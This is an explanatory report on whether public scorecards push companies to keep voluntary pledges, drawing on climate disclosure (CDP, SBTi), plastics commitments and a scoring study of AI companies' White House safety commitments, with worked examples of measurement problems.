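# Do Public Scorecards Make Companies Keep Voluntary Commitments? Evidence from Climate, Plastics and Frontier AI Safety

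## What a pledge scorecard is and what it would mean for one to work

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Companies have made pledges about greenhouse gas emissions, plastic packaging, working conditions in their supply chains and, more recently, the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Courts rarely enforce these pledges, so charities, research groups and coalitions have built scorecards, which are public comparisons of many companies on a common set of questions. The hope is that fear of damage to its reputation will make a company keep its word even when it faces no fine for breaking it. Climate and plastics have the longest record because many of their targets have already fallen due, while the AI schemes date only from 2023.

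The table explains the basic terms using an imaginary company that sells drinks in plastic bottles. Virgin plastic is newly made rather than recycled.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A public promise that no law obliges the company to make | The company promises to use less virgin plastic |
| Target | A pledge with a measurable quantity, a starting point and a deadline | It will cut virgin plastic by 20% from its 2020 level by 2030 |
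| Signatory | A company that has joined a shared set of pledges | It joins a packaging agreement alongside 200 other firms |
| Scorecard | A public comparison of companies on common questions, run by someone other than the companies | A charity ranks drinks companies on packaging every year |
| Indicator | One question on a scorecard, with a rule for answering it | "Has virgin plastic use fallen since 2020?" earns two points for a fall of 10% or more and one for a smaller fall |
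| Self-report | Information that comes from the company under judgement | The company enters its own tonnage on the charity's form |
| Verification | A check of a company's claim by an outsider who can see the underlying evidence | An inspector compares the tonnage with purchase records and stock |
| Assurance | A paid outside review of reported data against stated criteria, which does not judge whether the company will meet its target | An accounting firm, which the company hires, confirms that the tonnage follows the reporting rules |

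Climate schemes also use "validation" to mean checking that a company's target is ambitious enough under the scheme's rules. This check does not cover whether the company has met the target.

### The main schemes

CDP, a non-profit founded in 2000, sends companies environmental questionnaires and grades the replies. CDP (2026) reported that more than 22,100 companies disclosed data in 2025 and that it scored nearly 20,000 of them, with 877 on its top tier, the A List. CDP is a partner of the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which began in 2015 and validates corporate climate targets. At the end of 2025 the SBTi counted 9,764 companies with validated targets, up 40% in a year. The total had passed 11,000 by June 2026, when SBTi (2026) published version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, the rulebook for those targets. The SBTi is a borderline case of a scorecard because it approves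 targets but does not rank companies.

The main scheme in plastics is the Global Commitment, which the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity, leads with the UN Environment Programme. According to the foundation's *The Global Commitment 2025*, it has brought together more than 1,200 organisations, and the companies among them account for 20% of the world's plastic packaging. Their original targets ran to 2025. Wright (2026) noted in *One year in, the 2030 Plastics Agenda is in motion* that the foundation's report of 1 December 2026 closed that phase. A new phase runs to 2030.

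AI companies made their first large set of joint promises in July 2023, when seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would open their models to outside testing before release, guard them against theft and help users recognise AI-generated material. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies were the first to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit. A safety framework is a company's policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a set threshold.

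The best example of an AI scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. For the summer edition (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence that the institute had gathered for 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. The experts judge safety practice in general, so whether a company has kept its promises is only part of what they consider.

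### What a climate target covers

Climate targets divide a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is the company's direct emissions, such as those from the gas in a bakery chain's ovens and the diesel in its delivery vans. Scope 2 is the emissions from producing the energy it buys, such as the electricity for its shops. Scope 3 is the emissions of its suppliers and customers, such as those from the fertiliser on the wheat fields and the electricity used to toast the bread.

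A target may cover some scopes and leave out others. Suppose the bakery chain accounts for 100 units of emissions, with 6 in Scope 1, 4 in Scope 2 and 90 in Scope 3, and its target covers only Scopes 1 and 2. If it halves those, it removes 5 units and can truthfully announce a 50% cut in the emissions its target covers. But a 6% rise in Scope 3 over the same period would add 5.4 units, so its total emissions would go up.

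Companies also have the least control over their Scope 3 emissions. Watson (2026) explains in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* that the new rules require every company to set separate targets for all of its Scope 1 and all of its Scope 2 emissions. Scope 3 targets are compulsory only for one category of companies, typically larger ones in richer countries, and those companies can focus on the kinds of emission that each make up at least 5% of their Scope 3 total. Two companies with "SBTi-validated targets" may therefore have promised different things.

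### From promise to conduct

A scorecard can change what a company does only if every step in a sequence happens. First, the company makes a promise. The people who run the scorecard then turn it into indicators, gather evidence for each, combine the results into a score and publish it. Some audience reacts in a way the company cares about, or the company expects it to. Finally, the company changes its conduct.

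A scorecard's indicator can miss much of what a company promised, as one of the Seoul commitments shows. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. Anyone can check whether a company has published such thresholds. Finding out whether it would hold back a finished model is far harder, because the company would make that decision internally and may never have to. A scorecard that checks only whether thresholds are published could give full marks to a company that would release the model anyway.

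The end of the chain has a similar weakness, because the easiest response to a poor grade is often to publish a new document. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". A company could complete some of them, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, in a few weeks of drafting. Others, such as the advice that xAI build a substantial safety team, would change how the company works. Readers cannot tell from a higher grade which kind of change produced it.

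### Who could react

NewClimate Institute's *Net Zero Tracker*, a public database of climate targets, lists its intended users as campaigners, journalists, investors, policymakers and the public, groups with very different powers.

Investors can sell their shares, vote against directors, charge more for a loan or leave a company out of a fund. In 2026, more than 540 financial institutions are backing CDP's request for data from over 43,000 organisations. CDP says their uses for the answers include designing funds, assessing risk and talking with company managers.

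Customers can buy elsewhere if a company scores poorly. Shoppers seldom see a company's score, but corporate buyers can make disclosure a condition of a contract. In 2025, more than 270 large buyers used CDP to request data from about 45,000 suppliers. These figures don't show how many suppliers lost business over a poor score.

Job candidates can turn down an offer, and staff can resign, argue from within or report a broken promise to outsiders. Staff also see things that the people compiling a scorecard cannot, which is one reason the Future of Life Institute surveys AI companies about their whistleblower protections. Journalists can tell people with direct power over a company about its grade, though they have no such power themselves.

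Legislators can write a pledge into law or make disclosure compulsory, but they can also treat the pledge as a reason to delay legislation. Other public officials may oppose a scheme outright. ESG Today's *SBTi Passes 10,000 Companies with Validated Science-Based Climate Targets* reports that Florida's attorney general opened an investigation of the SBTi and CDP over possible antitrust violations, and that 23 US state attorneys general demanded information from the SBTi about its members. For a company that does business in those states, joining may carry political risks that offset any gain in reputation.

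### Disclosure, attainment and additional effect

People who say that a pledge scheme "works" may mean that companies earn high disclosure scores, which reward full and well-documented answers. They may also mean attainment, that companies reached the promised result by the deadline, or an additional effect, a result that would not have happened without the pledge or the scorecard.

An example with invented numbers shows how far these can diverge. One hundred firms pledge to cut their emissions by 30% in ten years. At the deadline, 90 of them file complete reports and receive the top disclosure grade. Of those 90, 60 have made the cut and 30 report that they missed it. The ten firms that filed poor reports also missed it. A researcher then looks at 100 similar firms that never made the pledge and finds that 55 of them made the same cut, perhaps because cleaner equipment had become cheaper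 for everyone.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top disclosure score | 90 of 100 pledging firms | 90% |
| Attainment | 60 of 100 pledging firms | 60% |
| Additional effect | 60% minus 55% | At most 5 percentage points |

The additional effect is "at most" 5 points because firms choose whether to pledge. A firm that already plans to close its oldest plant can easily pledge a cut, and a researcher who matches firms by size and industry will not see that plan. If 3 of the 60 successes were firms like this that would have made the cut anyway, the effect falls to 2 points. But the 5-point ceiling assumes that the pledge did not influence the comparison group. If pledging firms pushed their rivals or suppliers to make the same cut, simple subtraction would understate the effect.

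A gap of 5 points could also easily arise by chance if the true effect were zero, because with 100 firms in each group, the standard error of the difference (its typical random variation) is about 7 points. Even a well-established gap would reflect the combined effect of the pledge and the scorecard. To isolate the scorecard's effect, a researcher needs scored and unscored firms that are otherwise alike, and usually compares how each group changed over time, a method known as difference-in-differences.

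Low attainment can also hide a real effect. If 30 of 100 pledging firms and 5 of 100 others had made the cut, attainment would be only 30%, but the additional effect could be as large as 25 points. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation defends the Global Commitment this way, arguing that its signatories have outperformed the wider market even where they will miss their targets. This reasoning is sound, but only if the companies that signed were not already the ones most likely to improve.

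### The case for scorecards and the case against

Supporters can argue that scorecards are inexpensive and quick to produce. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) assessed the climate targets of more than 4,000 countries, regions, cities and companies with the help of hundreds of volunteers. The first AI Safety Index appeared in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. Scorecards also need no legislation and can cover companies in many countries. The UK government stressed that the Seoul signatories included companies from the United States, China and the Middle East. No single country's law would easily reach all of them.

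They also claim that common questions make companies comparable. That claim has weakened as schemes have given members more freedom to set targets that suit their circumstances, which may be more realistic but are harder to rank. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) warned that similar companies in one sector may now set different targets for their suppliers' and customers' emissions, which outsiders could struggle to compare. Rachal's *EMF evolves its approach to collective plastic reduction* (2026) reported that signatories in the new phase of the Global Commitment set their own goals and report against them individually.

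Critics object that scorecards reward companies for making promises. The SBTi's own case to business partly supports this objection. In the foreword to the new standard, SBTi chair Francesco Starace wrote that recognition by the SBTi gives companies an advantage in raising capital and winning customers. A company can benefit from the day the SBTi validates its target, years before anyone knows whether its emissions will fall. Starace also conceded that companies have found it harder to deliver on commitments than to make them. The objection would be much weaker if companies that later missed or abandoned their targets also lost those benefits.

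A related complaint is that the checks are weak. Much of the evidence is self-reported, and the law firm Slaughter and May explained that, until now, the SBTi validated a target when the company set it and then every five years. Version 2.0 of the SBTi's standard adds an assessment at the end of each target period, for which larger companies will need independent assurance. Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* described this assurance as covering the reported data and the calculations behind them. But validation under these rules opens only in early 2027, and companies will pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis, so a company can miss a target without necessarily losing its standing with the SBTi.

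The last objection concerns regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but added, in remarks quoted by Tech Monitor, that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. *The Ellen MacArthur Foundation 2025 Progress Report Explained*, from the campaign group Surfers Against Sewage, argued that companies would miss their plastics targets unless governments set enforceable ones. Both statements are compatible with pledges doing some good. The more damaging charge is that pledges reduce the pressure for a law that would have done more. Defenders reply that a pledge can make later legislation easier by showing what companies are able to do and getting them used to reporting it. Settling the matter would require knowing what legislators would have done if the companies had promised nothing, and there is seldom a comparison group for that.

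## Turning a promise into questions that can be scored

Companies rarely say in a pledge what would count as keeping it, so the people who run a scorecard have to decide. The commitments AI companies made to the White House from 2023 are a good case for studying those decisions, because one research team has published its indicators, its answers and a reason for each answer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 judgements.

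The companies signed in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, and Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September. Apple signed in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

The companies all made essentially the same eight promises, which are set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). None of the eight is a target, since the text has no quantities, starting points or deadlines. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

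The table lists each commitment, the number of indicators the researchers wrote for it, and the share of available points the 16 companies earned. "Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find how it could fail or cause harm. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
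|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts test models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and from their own staff | 3 | 17% or 23% (explained below) |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
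| Watermarking and provenance | Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish the capabilities, limitations, proper uses and test results of major new models | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Prioritise research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about AI | 3 | 35% |

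Each indicator is scored yes (one point) or no (zero), and a company's overall score is its points divided by 30. Public reporting therefore counts more than three times as much as third-party reporting, only because its text contains more items to split into indicators.

### One commitment in detail

The seventh commitment, on societal risk research, shows how the splitting worked. Its key sentence begins "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" (the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content on a company's products), then lists AI safety research, privacy, protecting children and managing risks proactively. Wang and colleagues turned the first four of these five items into indicators and wrote a test for each.

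| Indicator | What a company had to show | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does it empower its trust and safety team? | Its documents name such a team and indicate that the team has adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both | 2 of 16 |
| Does it advance AI safety research? | It produces research, or develops tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 of 16 |
| Does it take steps to advance privacy? | It works to reduce privacy risks from what its models generate or from stored user data | 10 of 16 |
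| Does it take steps to protect children? | It works with groups such as the non-profit Thorn against child sexual abuse material, and designs its AI services to limit such misuse | 11 of 16 |

Only Google and Inflection passed the trust and safety test. Google's team reviews products before launch, and Inflection's safety team has the authority to block malicious users. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee but failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. Apple failed because it named a "Responsible AI" team without explaining what power the team had.

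The White House text doesn't define "empowering", so the researchers had to choose the requirements. Their choices are reasonable, but OpenAI's zero may partly reflect the name it gives its safety staff. Other researchers could have asked whether anyone responsible for safety can delay a launch, and might have given the point to different companies.

Splitting the sentence also left out research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", which is in the commitment's title but not in any of the four indicators. Adobe had published research on fairness in AI, but the researchers decided that this was not AI safety research, so Adobe earned nothing for it under this commitment.

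### How the researchers reached their answers

The researchers used only material that the companies had released by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, arguing that this was fairer because each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. They collected documents such as technical reports, safety policies and blog posts, then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the pages it found. For indicators about a particular model, they judged each company on its flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Llama 3.3 for Meta.

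Two of the four researchers independently answered all 480 questions, giving a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But the final answers split almost evenly between yes and no, and two people guessing at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore only roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

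The disagreements averaged about seven per company, and each answer moves a company's overall score by 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies mean little. However, the researchers refined their tests as disagreements came up, so two new scorers using the final versions might agree more often.

### What the scores were

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the first group of signatories had signed 17 months before. In the published paper, the mean score is 53.3% and the median is 50%.

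The six highest-scoring companies were also the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Its members averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten signatories. About 5 of the 34 percentage points between the groups come from two indicators, one on sharing information with other companies and one on belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. The researchers accepted Forum membership as evidence for both, and few non-members earned those points.

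Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69% against 45% for those that signed in September. However, six of the seven July signatories were Forum members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, so it is hard to separate the effect of signing early from that of Forum membership. The researchers suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

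### An average that cannot be right

For model-weight security, the paper gives an average score of 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. It also reports that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and that none received full marks. The 22.9% average is incompatible with those two statements.

With three indicators and 16 companies, there were 48 points to earn. If 11 companies earned nothing and none of the other five got full marks, those five could have earned at most two points each, or 10 of the 48 (20.8%) in total.

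The longer version of the paper lists every answer, which shows where the problem comes from. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google earned one each, for a total of 8 out of 48, or 16.7%. But Palantir is also listed with all three points. It sells data-analysis software, and the researchers answered yes by default because they did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Including those points raises the total to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, but then only ten companies have zero and one has full marks. The published text seems to have combined an average that includes Palantir's default points with a count of zeros that excludes them.

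The same points explain most of the differences in the overall mean, which ranges from 52% to 54% across versions of the paper. The company scores in the published text average 52.5%, while the full grid of answers averages 53.3%. The difference is four points out of 480. Three are Palantir's, and the fourth is a point for information sharing that Scale AI has in the grid but not in the written justifications.

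These discrepancies are too small to affect the paper's main findings. Readers could trace them only because the researchers published all their answers, and could not do so with a scorecard that releases only final grades.

### Questions that do not apply

Palantir's case raises the question of how to score a company that has nothing a promise could apply to. A zero would penalise it for failing to protect models it may not have, while full marks would credit it for security nobody has observed.

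The problem is larger for watermarking. Half of the signatories had flagship models that did not produce audio or images, and the researchers gave each of them all four points, as many as Apple earned on the entire scorecard. Those defaults make up 32 of the 59 points earned on this commitment and help to explain its 92% average. The other eight companies averaged 84%, which was still the highest for any commitment.

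A scorer could instead drop the questions that don't apply and divide by the number that remain. Doing this for the eight companies without audio or image models, and for Palantir's model weights, lowers the overall mean from 53% to about 49%. It also changes some rankings. Cohere, for example, would fall from 43% to 35%, slightly below Adobe's 37%.

Scorers also have to judge which questions apply to each company. The security commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Stability AI publishes model weights openly, so the commitment could protect those weights only until their release. Stability AI still received three zeros where Palantir received three points.

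The July 2023 text also limited its promises about particular models to those more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the second group of companies, instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. On a literal reading, a July signatory that never surpassed GPT-4 had promised nothing under those clauses. The researchers made the comparison simpler by judging every company on its flagship model, but they may have tested some companies on promises that did not yet bind them.

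### Vague wording

President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, as saying that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. He also pointed out how little some of them required. For example, a company could exclude many problems with its models from its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and still arguably comply.

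The average of 53% looks much worse, partly because Wang and colleagues covered more companies, including several that scored poorly, and partly because they set stricter tests than the wording requires. The clearest example is bug bounties. The White House text lets companies either create new bounties or include AI systems in existing ones, but the researchers scored these as two separate indicators. Amazon, Google, Meta and Adobe extended existing programmes, so they received only half marks even though the text required only one of the two. If either option earned full marks, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%.

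Assessors can also disagree about what a company has done. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, one for expanding its bounty to include model issues. The assessors may have had different kinds of "issue" in mind, and the commitment leaves it largely unclear which kinds matter.

Even with written tests, vague terms can lead to uneven standards. One indicator gives a company a point for reporting its model's limitations. Cohere received the point for listing the languages its model supports, and Google for a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI described several safety challenges for o1 but received no point because the researchers wanted a comprehensive account of the model's limitations.

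Companies tend to interpret their own commitments generously. Meta argued that it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program without specifying that the program covered its AI systems.

The researchers also decided that harmful conduct would not cancel out credit for constructive steps. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but the point does not measure a company's overall effect on children.

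### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers did not find enough published evidence. The companies promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. A company with excellent security that keeps the details private therefore gets the same score as one with poor security. It may have good reason to do so, since those details could help an attacker.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but defend their approach. The companies made the commitments publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. At least one company also met each security indicator, which suggests that others could reveal more without putting themselves at risk. This is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show how well the silent companies protect their models. The low average for security is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of negligence.

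Companies with different amounts of evidence can also receive the same zero. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Palantir also received zero, because the researchers found no relevant evidence.

### No baseline from before the pledge

The scorecard describes companies at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether they changed after signing. The automated search covered company actions since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures, and some of the evidence is older. Salesforce signed in September 2023 but earned its child-protection point for a role in an industry task force, for which the researchers cite a 2019 document. Meta's points for supporting climate research and AI education are based on documents from 2022.

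Such answers can correctly describe what a company does, but the pledge cannot have caused practices that predate it. The researchers could have estimated the change by applying the same 30 indicators to evidence from before July 2023, though companies might then appear to improve just by documenting existing practices. A comparison group would also be hard to find, because most leading American developers signed.

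### The case for yes-or-no answers

Letter grades and points out of ten can record partial progress, which binary indicators cannot. Wang and colleagues accept that their binary method may be reductive, but they argue that it breaks a broad promise into parts a scorer can decide one at a time, and that narrow tests leave less room for personal judgement. They add that a scorer only has to find one dividing line instead of deciding whether a company deserves a six or a seven, and that anyone who dislikes the result can combine the published answers differently.

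The last reason is persuasive, as the recalculations above show. The case for reduced subjectivity is weaker, because the scorers still had to decide where to set each threshold and initially disagreed about almost a quarter of the answers. A few indicators also failed to distinguish between the companies, since all 16 reported their models' capabilities and belonged to a suitable forum, and none passed the test for helping citizens understand AI.

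The researchers blame many of their difficulties on how the White House and the companies wrote the commitments, and they make three recommendations:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it. For trust and safety teams, for example, a company could promise to publish the team's size and a list of the launches it has the power to delay.
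- **Fit the commitment to the company.** Governments should write commitments for individual companies or for a particular role, such as developing models. A separate set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, from 2024, did this by giving Meta and Microsoft different obligations for their different platforms.
- **Let the public check.** Companies should report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing, and clarify what they changed because of it.

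The first two would remove much of the guesswork described above, though companies may be less willing to sign a promise if others could easily tell when they broke it. The third would reduce the number of zeros given only because a company disclosed nothing, but outsiders would still need to verify what companies report about themselves.

Companies can also take such information down. The researchers praised a web page on which Anthropic matched its commitments to its actions. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* reported that, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project, Anthropic had deleted its 2023 White House commitments from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them.

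## Where the evidence comes from and who checks it

The researchers who scored the White House commitments could use only what the companies chose to publish. A questionnaire can collect more because every company gets the same questions, but the companies still write the answers. CDP runs the largest questionnaire of this kind, and several researchers have tested how reliable the answers are.

### How the CDP questionnaire works

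CDP sends companies its questionnaire on behalf of investors and corporate buyers who ask for the data, and companies can decline to answer. *TCFD Climate Risk Disclosures* (Demers and Metzner, 2021) reports 300 responses in 2004 and more than 9,600 in 2020. Over 160 companies that answered the questions about climate risk in 2019 did not answer them in 2020.

Participating companies report their emissions in each scope, their reduction targets, and the risks climate change poses to their business, with an estimate of what each risk could cost. The risk questions follow recommendations from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which an international body of financial regulators set up to help investors see how climate change threatens companies' finances.

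CDP then scores the answers at four levels, using a method it publishes. Companies earn disclosure points for complete answers, awareness points for assessing how environmental problems affect them, management points for acting on those problems, and leadership points for following what CDP considers best practice. The levels correspond to grades from D up to A, and a company must earn enough points at one level before CDP considers the next. A company that receives a request and provides too little information gets an F.

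In a simplified question about emissions targets, a company might earn disclosure points for giving the starting year, the deadline and the size of the cut, management points for having an active target, and leadership points if the SBTi has validated that target. The company could earn many of these points before its emissions had fallen at all.

CDP told Demers and Metzner that it does some checks on whether answers are reasonable but does not certify that they are correct. It does not require an audit, though companies can earn points by having an outside firm review their emissions data. A company can therefore score as well with a plausible but false number as with a true one.

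### Errors in the answers

Demers and Metzner manually reviewed the figures that companies gave CDP from 2018 to 2020 for the financial impact of climate risks. They judged at least 7% unusable and another 9% suspect. Some companies had entered percentages where the form asked for an amount of money. The 2018 form also accepted no more than 12 digits, which caused trouble for large South Korean companies because an impact of one trillion won, then about $900 million, takes 13.

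These mistakes look more like the result of carelessness and a badly designed form than of deceit. Definite errors fell from 366 in 2018 to 220 in 2020, and CDP seems to have fixed the worst problems with the form. The error rates apply only to estimates of financial impact, so we cannot infer from them how many of the emissions figures were wrong.

But the 7% is a minimum, because the researchers could identify only answers that contradicted themselves or made no sense. Nobody else keeps a record of what a company expects a flood to cost it. If a company's staff had estimated a loss of $50 million but it reported $10 million, neither the researchers nor CDP would have noticed.

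### Writing answers for points

A company can also raise its score by concentrating on whatever earns the most points. Callery and Perkins (2017), in *Unmasking Strategic Disclosure*, used several statistical methods to look for this behaviour in CDP data. They concluded that, to maximise their scores, companies tend to give misleading accounts of their performance without substantially improving it.

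Patrick Callery reconstructed CDP's scoring method to see how many points each part of an answer was worth, then compared those points with companies' disclosures and carbon emissions. Companies put more effort into the parts of the questionnaire that carried more points, and they changed their disclosures when CDP changed the value of a question.

The more convincing evidence is that companies' answers change after CDP changes the points for a question. Companies might write more about high-value questions because those questions cover the most important subjects, and CDP might give them more points for the same reason, but that doesn't explain the timing as well. If CDP doubled the points for describing how a company's board oversees climate risk, for example, the company could write a longer description the next year without its board doing anything differently.

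CDP could reasonably reply that its scoring is meant to change what companies do. If it gives more credit for measuring suppliers' emissions and companies start measuring them, investors learn something useful. This defence is stronger the more real work a good answer requires, so it is weakest for questions about plans and policies, where skilled writing alone can improve a company's answer.

Callery also found that higher CDP ratings were not, on average, associated with better emissions performance. The ratings cover governance, risk and planning as well as emissions, and a good plan may take years to reduce emissions. The finding doesn't show that companies with an A pollute more than others or that their answers are false. But for an investor who wants shares in lower-emitting companies, the tonnages that companies report to CDP would probably be a better guide than the ratings, provided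 that they are accurate.

### Comparing reports with fuel records

Outsiders can sometimes check a power company's voluntarily reported emissions without its help. The carbon dioxide from a power station depends mainly on how much fuel it burns and how much carbon the fuel contains. A plant that burns a million tonnes of coal, for example, will emit roughly two million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

According to *Nothing but the Truth?* (de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson, 2020), Kim and Lyon did this check for American electric utilities in 2011. They compared the emissions that utilities had reported to a voluntary register at the US Department of Energy with emissions calculated from fuel consumption, and found that they differed. The 2020 paper cites this as an example of companies exaggerating their environmental record. A utility could do so without entering a false number, by leaving out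 the plants where emissions had risen.

Few other pledges can be checked so easily against existing records. Nothing comparable to a fuel record exists for a software company's purchases from thousands of suppliers, or for how carefully an AI company guards its model weights. The utilities' discrepancies are therefore a reason for caution about voluntary reports in general, but we can't use them to estimate how large the discrepancies are in other industries.

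### How accounting rules can create progress

Even an accurate report can mislead, because companies have some choice about how to count. The clearest case is Scope 2 (emissions from purchased energy), which companies report in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local power grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, and lets the company count renewable energy certificates. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity that a renewable generator has produced, and a company can buy certificates separately from the electricity itself.

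Suppose a company buys all its electricity from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. In the second year it uses 10% more electricity and buys enough certificates to cover all of it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 10,000 MWh | 11,000 MWh | +10% |
| Certificates bought | 0 | 11,000 | |
| Location-based emissions | 4,000 tonnes | 4,400 tonnes | +10% |
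| Market-based emissions | 4,000 tonnes | 0 tonnes | -100% |

If certificates cost $3 each, the company has spent $33,000 to eliminate its market-based emissions while drawing more power from the same grid. Tonello's *Emission Impossible*, an article based on research by the Conference Board, a business research group, names Nvidia and T-Mobile among the real companies that reported zero market-based Scope 2 emissions in 2025 despite substantial location-based ones.

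The market-based method sensibly gives companies credit for paying more for clean electricity under contract, since they can't choose which power stations supply them. A long-term contract can also help a developer borrow the money for a new wind farm. But a certificate from a dam that opened decades ago may change nothing, since the dam would have run anyway. Both purchases count the same in the market-based figure, even though one may add much more clean electricity than the other.

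Across the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US-listed companies, median location-based emissions fell by about 39% between 2021 and 2025, and median market-based emissions fell by about 59%. Tonello attributes the sharper fall to companies' use of contracts and certificates to lower the emissions they report. The gap of 20 percentage points only roughly measures how much these contracts and certificates contributed, because the median company may differ between the two measures.

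The location-based figure does not isolate a company's own efforts either. If the grid in the example emitted only 0.3 tonnes per MWh, every customer's location-based emissions would fall by 25% even if none of them had done anything. To measure what a company has achieved, a scorecard needs both figures and the amount of electricity used.

The rules may become stricter. The GHG Protocol, whose accounting standards most companies use, opened a consultation on its Scope 2 rules in October 2025. Its proposals would require stronger evidence that a company's clean electricity matches its consumption by time and location. If the company in the example used 5,000 of its 11,000 MWh at night and held only solar certificates, those 5,000 MWh would no longer count as clean, and its market-based emissions would be 2,000 tonnes instead of zero. The changes were still proposals in 2026, when Tonello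 warned that companies relying on annual purchases might have to report smaller reductions or revise their targets.

Companies often lack the supplier and customer data they need to measure Scope 3 emissions, so they multiply an activity, such as the distance that lorries carry their goods, by a standard estimate of its emissions. When updated estimates for transport and distribution changed the trend in eBay's reported Scope 3 emissions, the company had to choose between using the better numbers and keeping its results comparable with earlier years, though its actual emissions would have been the same either way.

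### What assurance covers

In 2024, according to Tonello, about 7 in 10 S&P 500 companies had outside assurance for their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and more than half had it for Scope 3. The reviewer looks at the company's data, methods, internal controls and calculations.

Reviews vary in depth, so a reader who sees only the word "assured" can't tell how thoroughly the figures were checked. For limited assurance, the reviewer does relatively few tests and concludes only that it saw nothing to suggest a serious error. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer does more testing and gives a positive opinion that the figures are sound, much as in an audit of financial accounts.

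Assurance can catch arithmetic mistakes and missing sites, which makes it more useful than CDP's reasonableness checks. But the reviewer accepts the accounting rules as they are, so in the certificate example, a reviewer using the market-based method would correctly confirm that the company's emissions were zero.

A company can also have assured data while being far off its target. Suppose it has promised to cut its emissions from 10,000 tonnes to 5,000 by 2030, and reports 10,500 tonnes in 2025. If the records support that number, the reviewer will approve it, even though emissions have risen.

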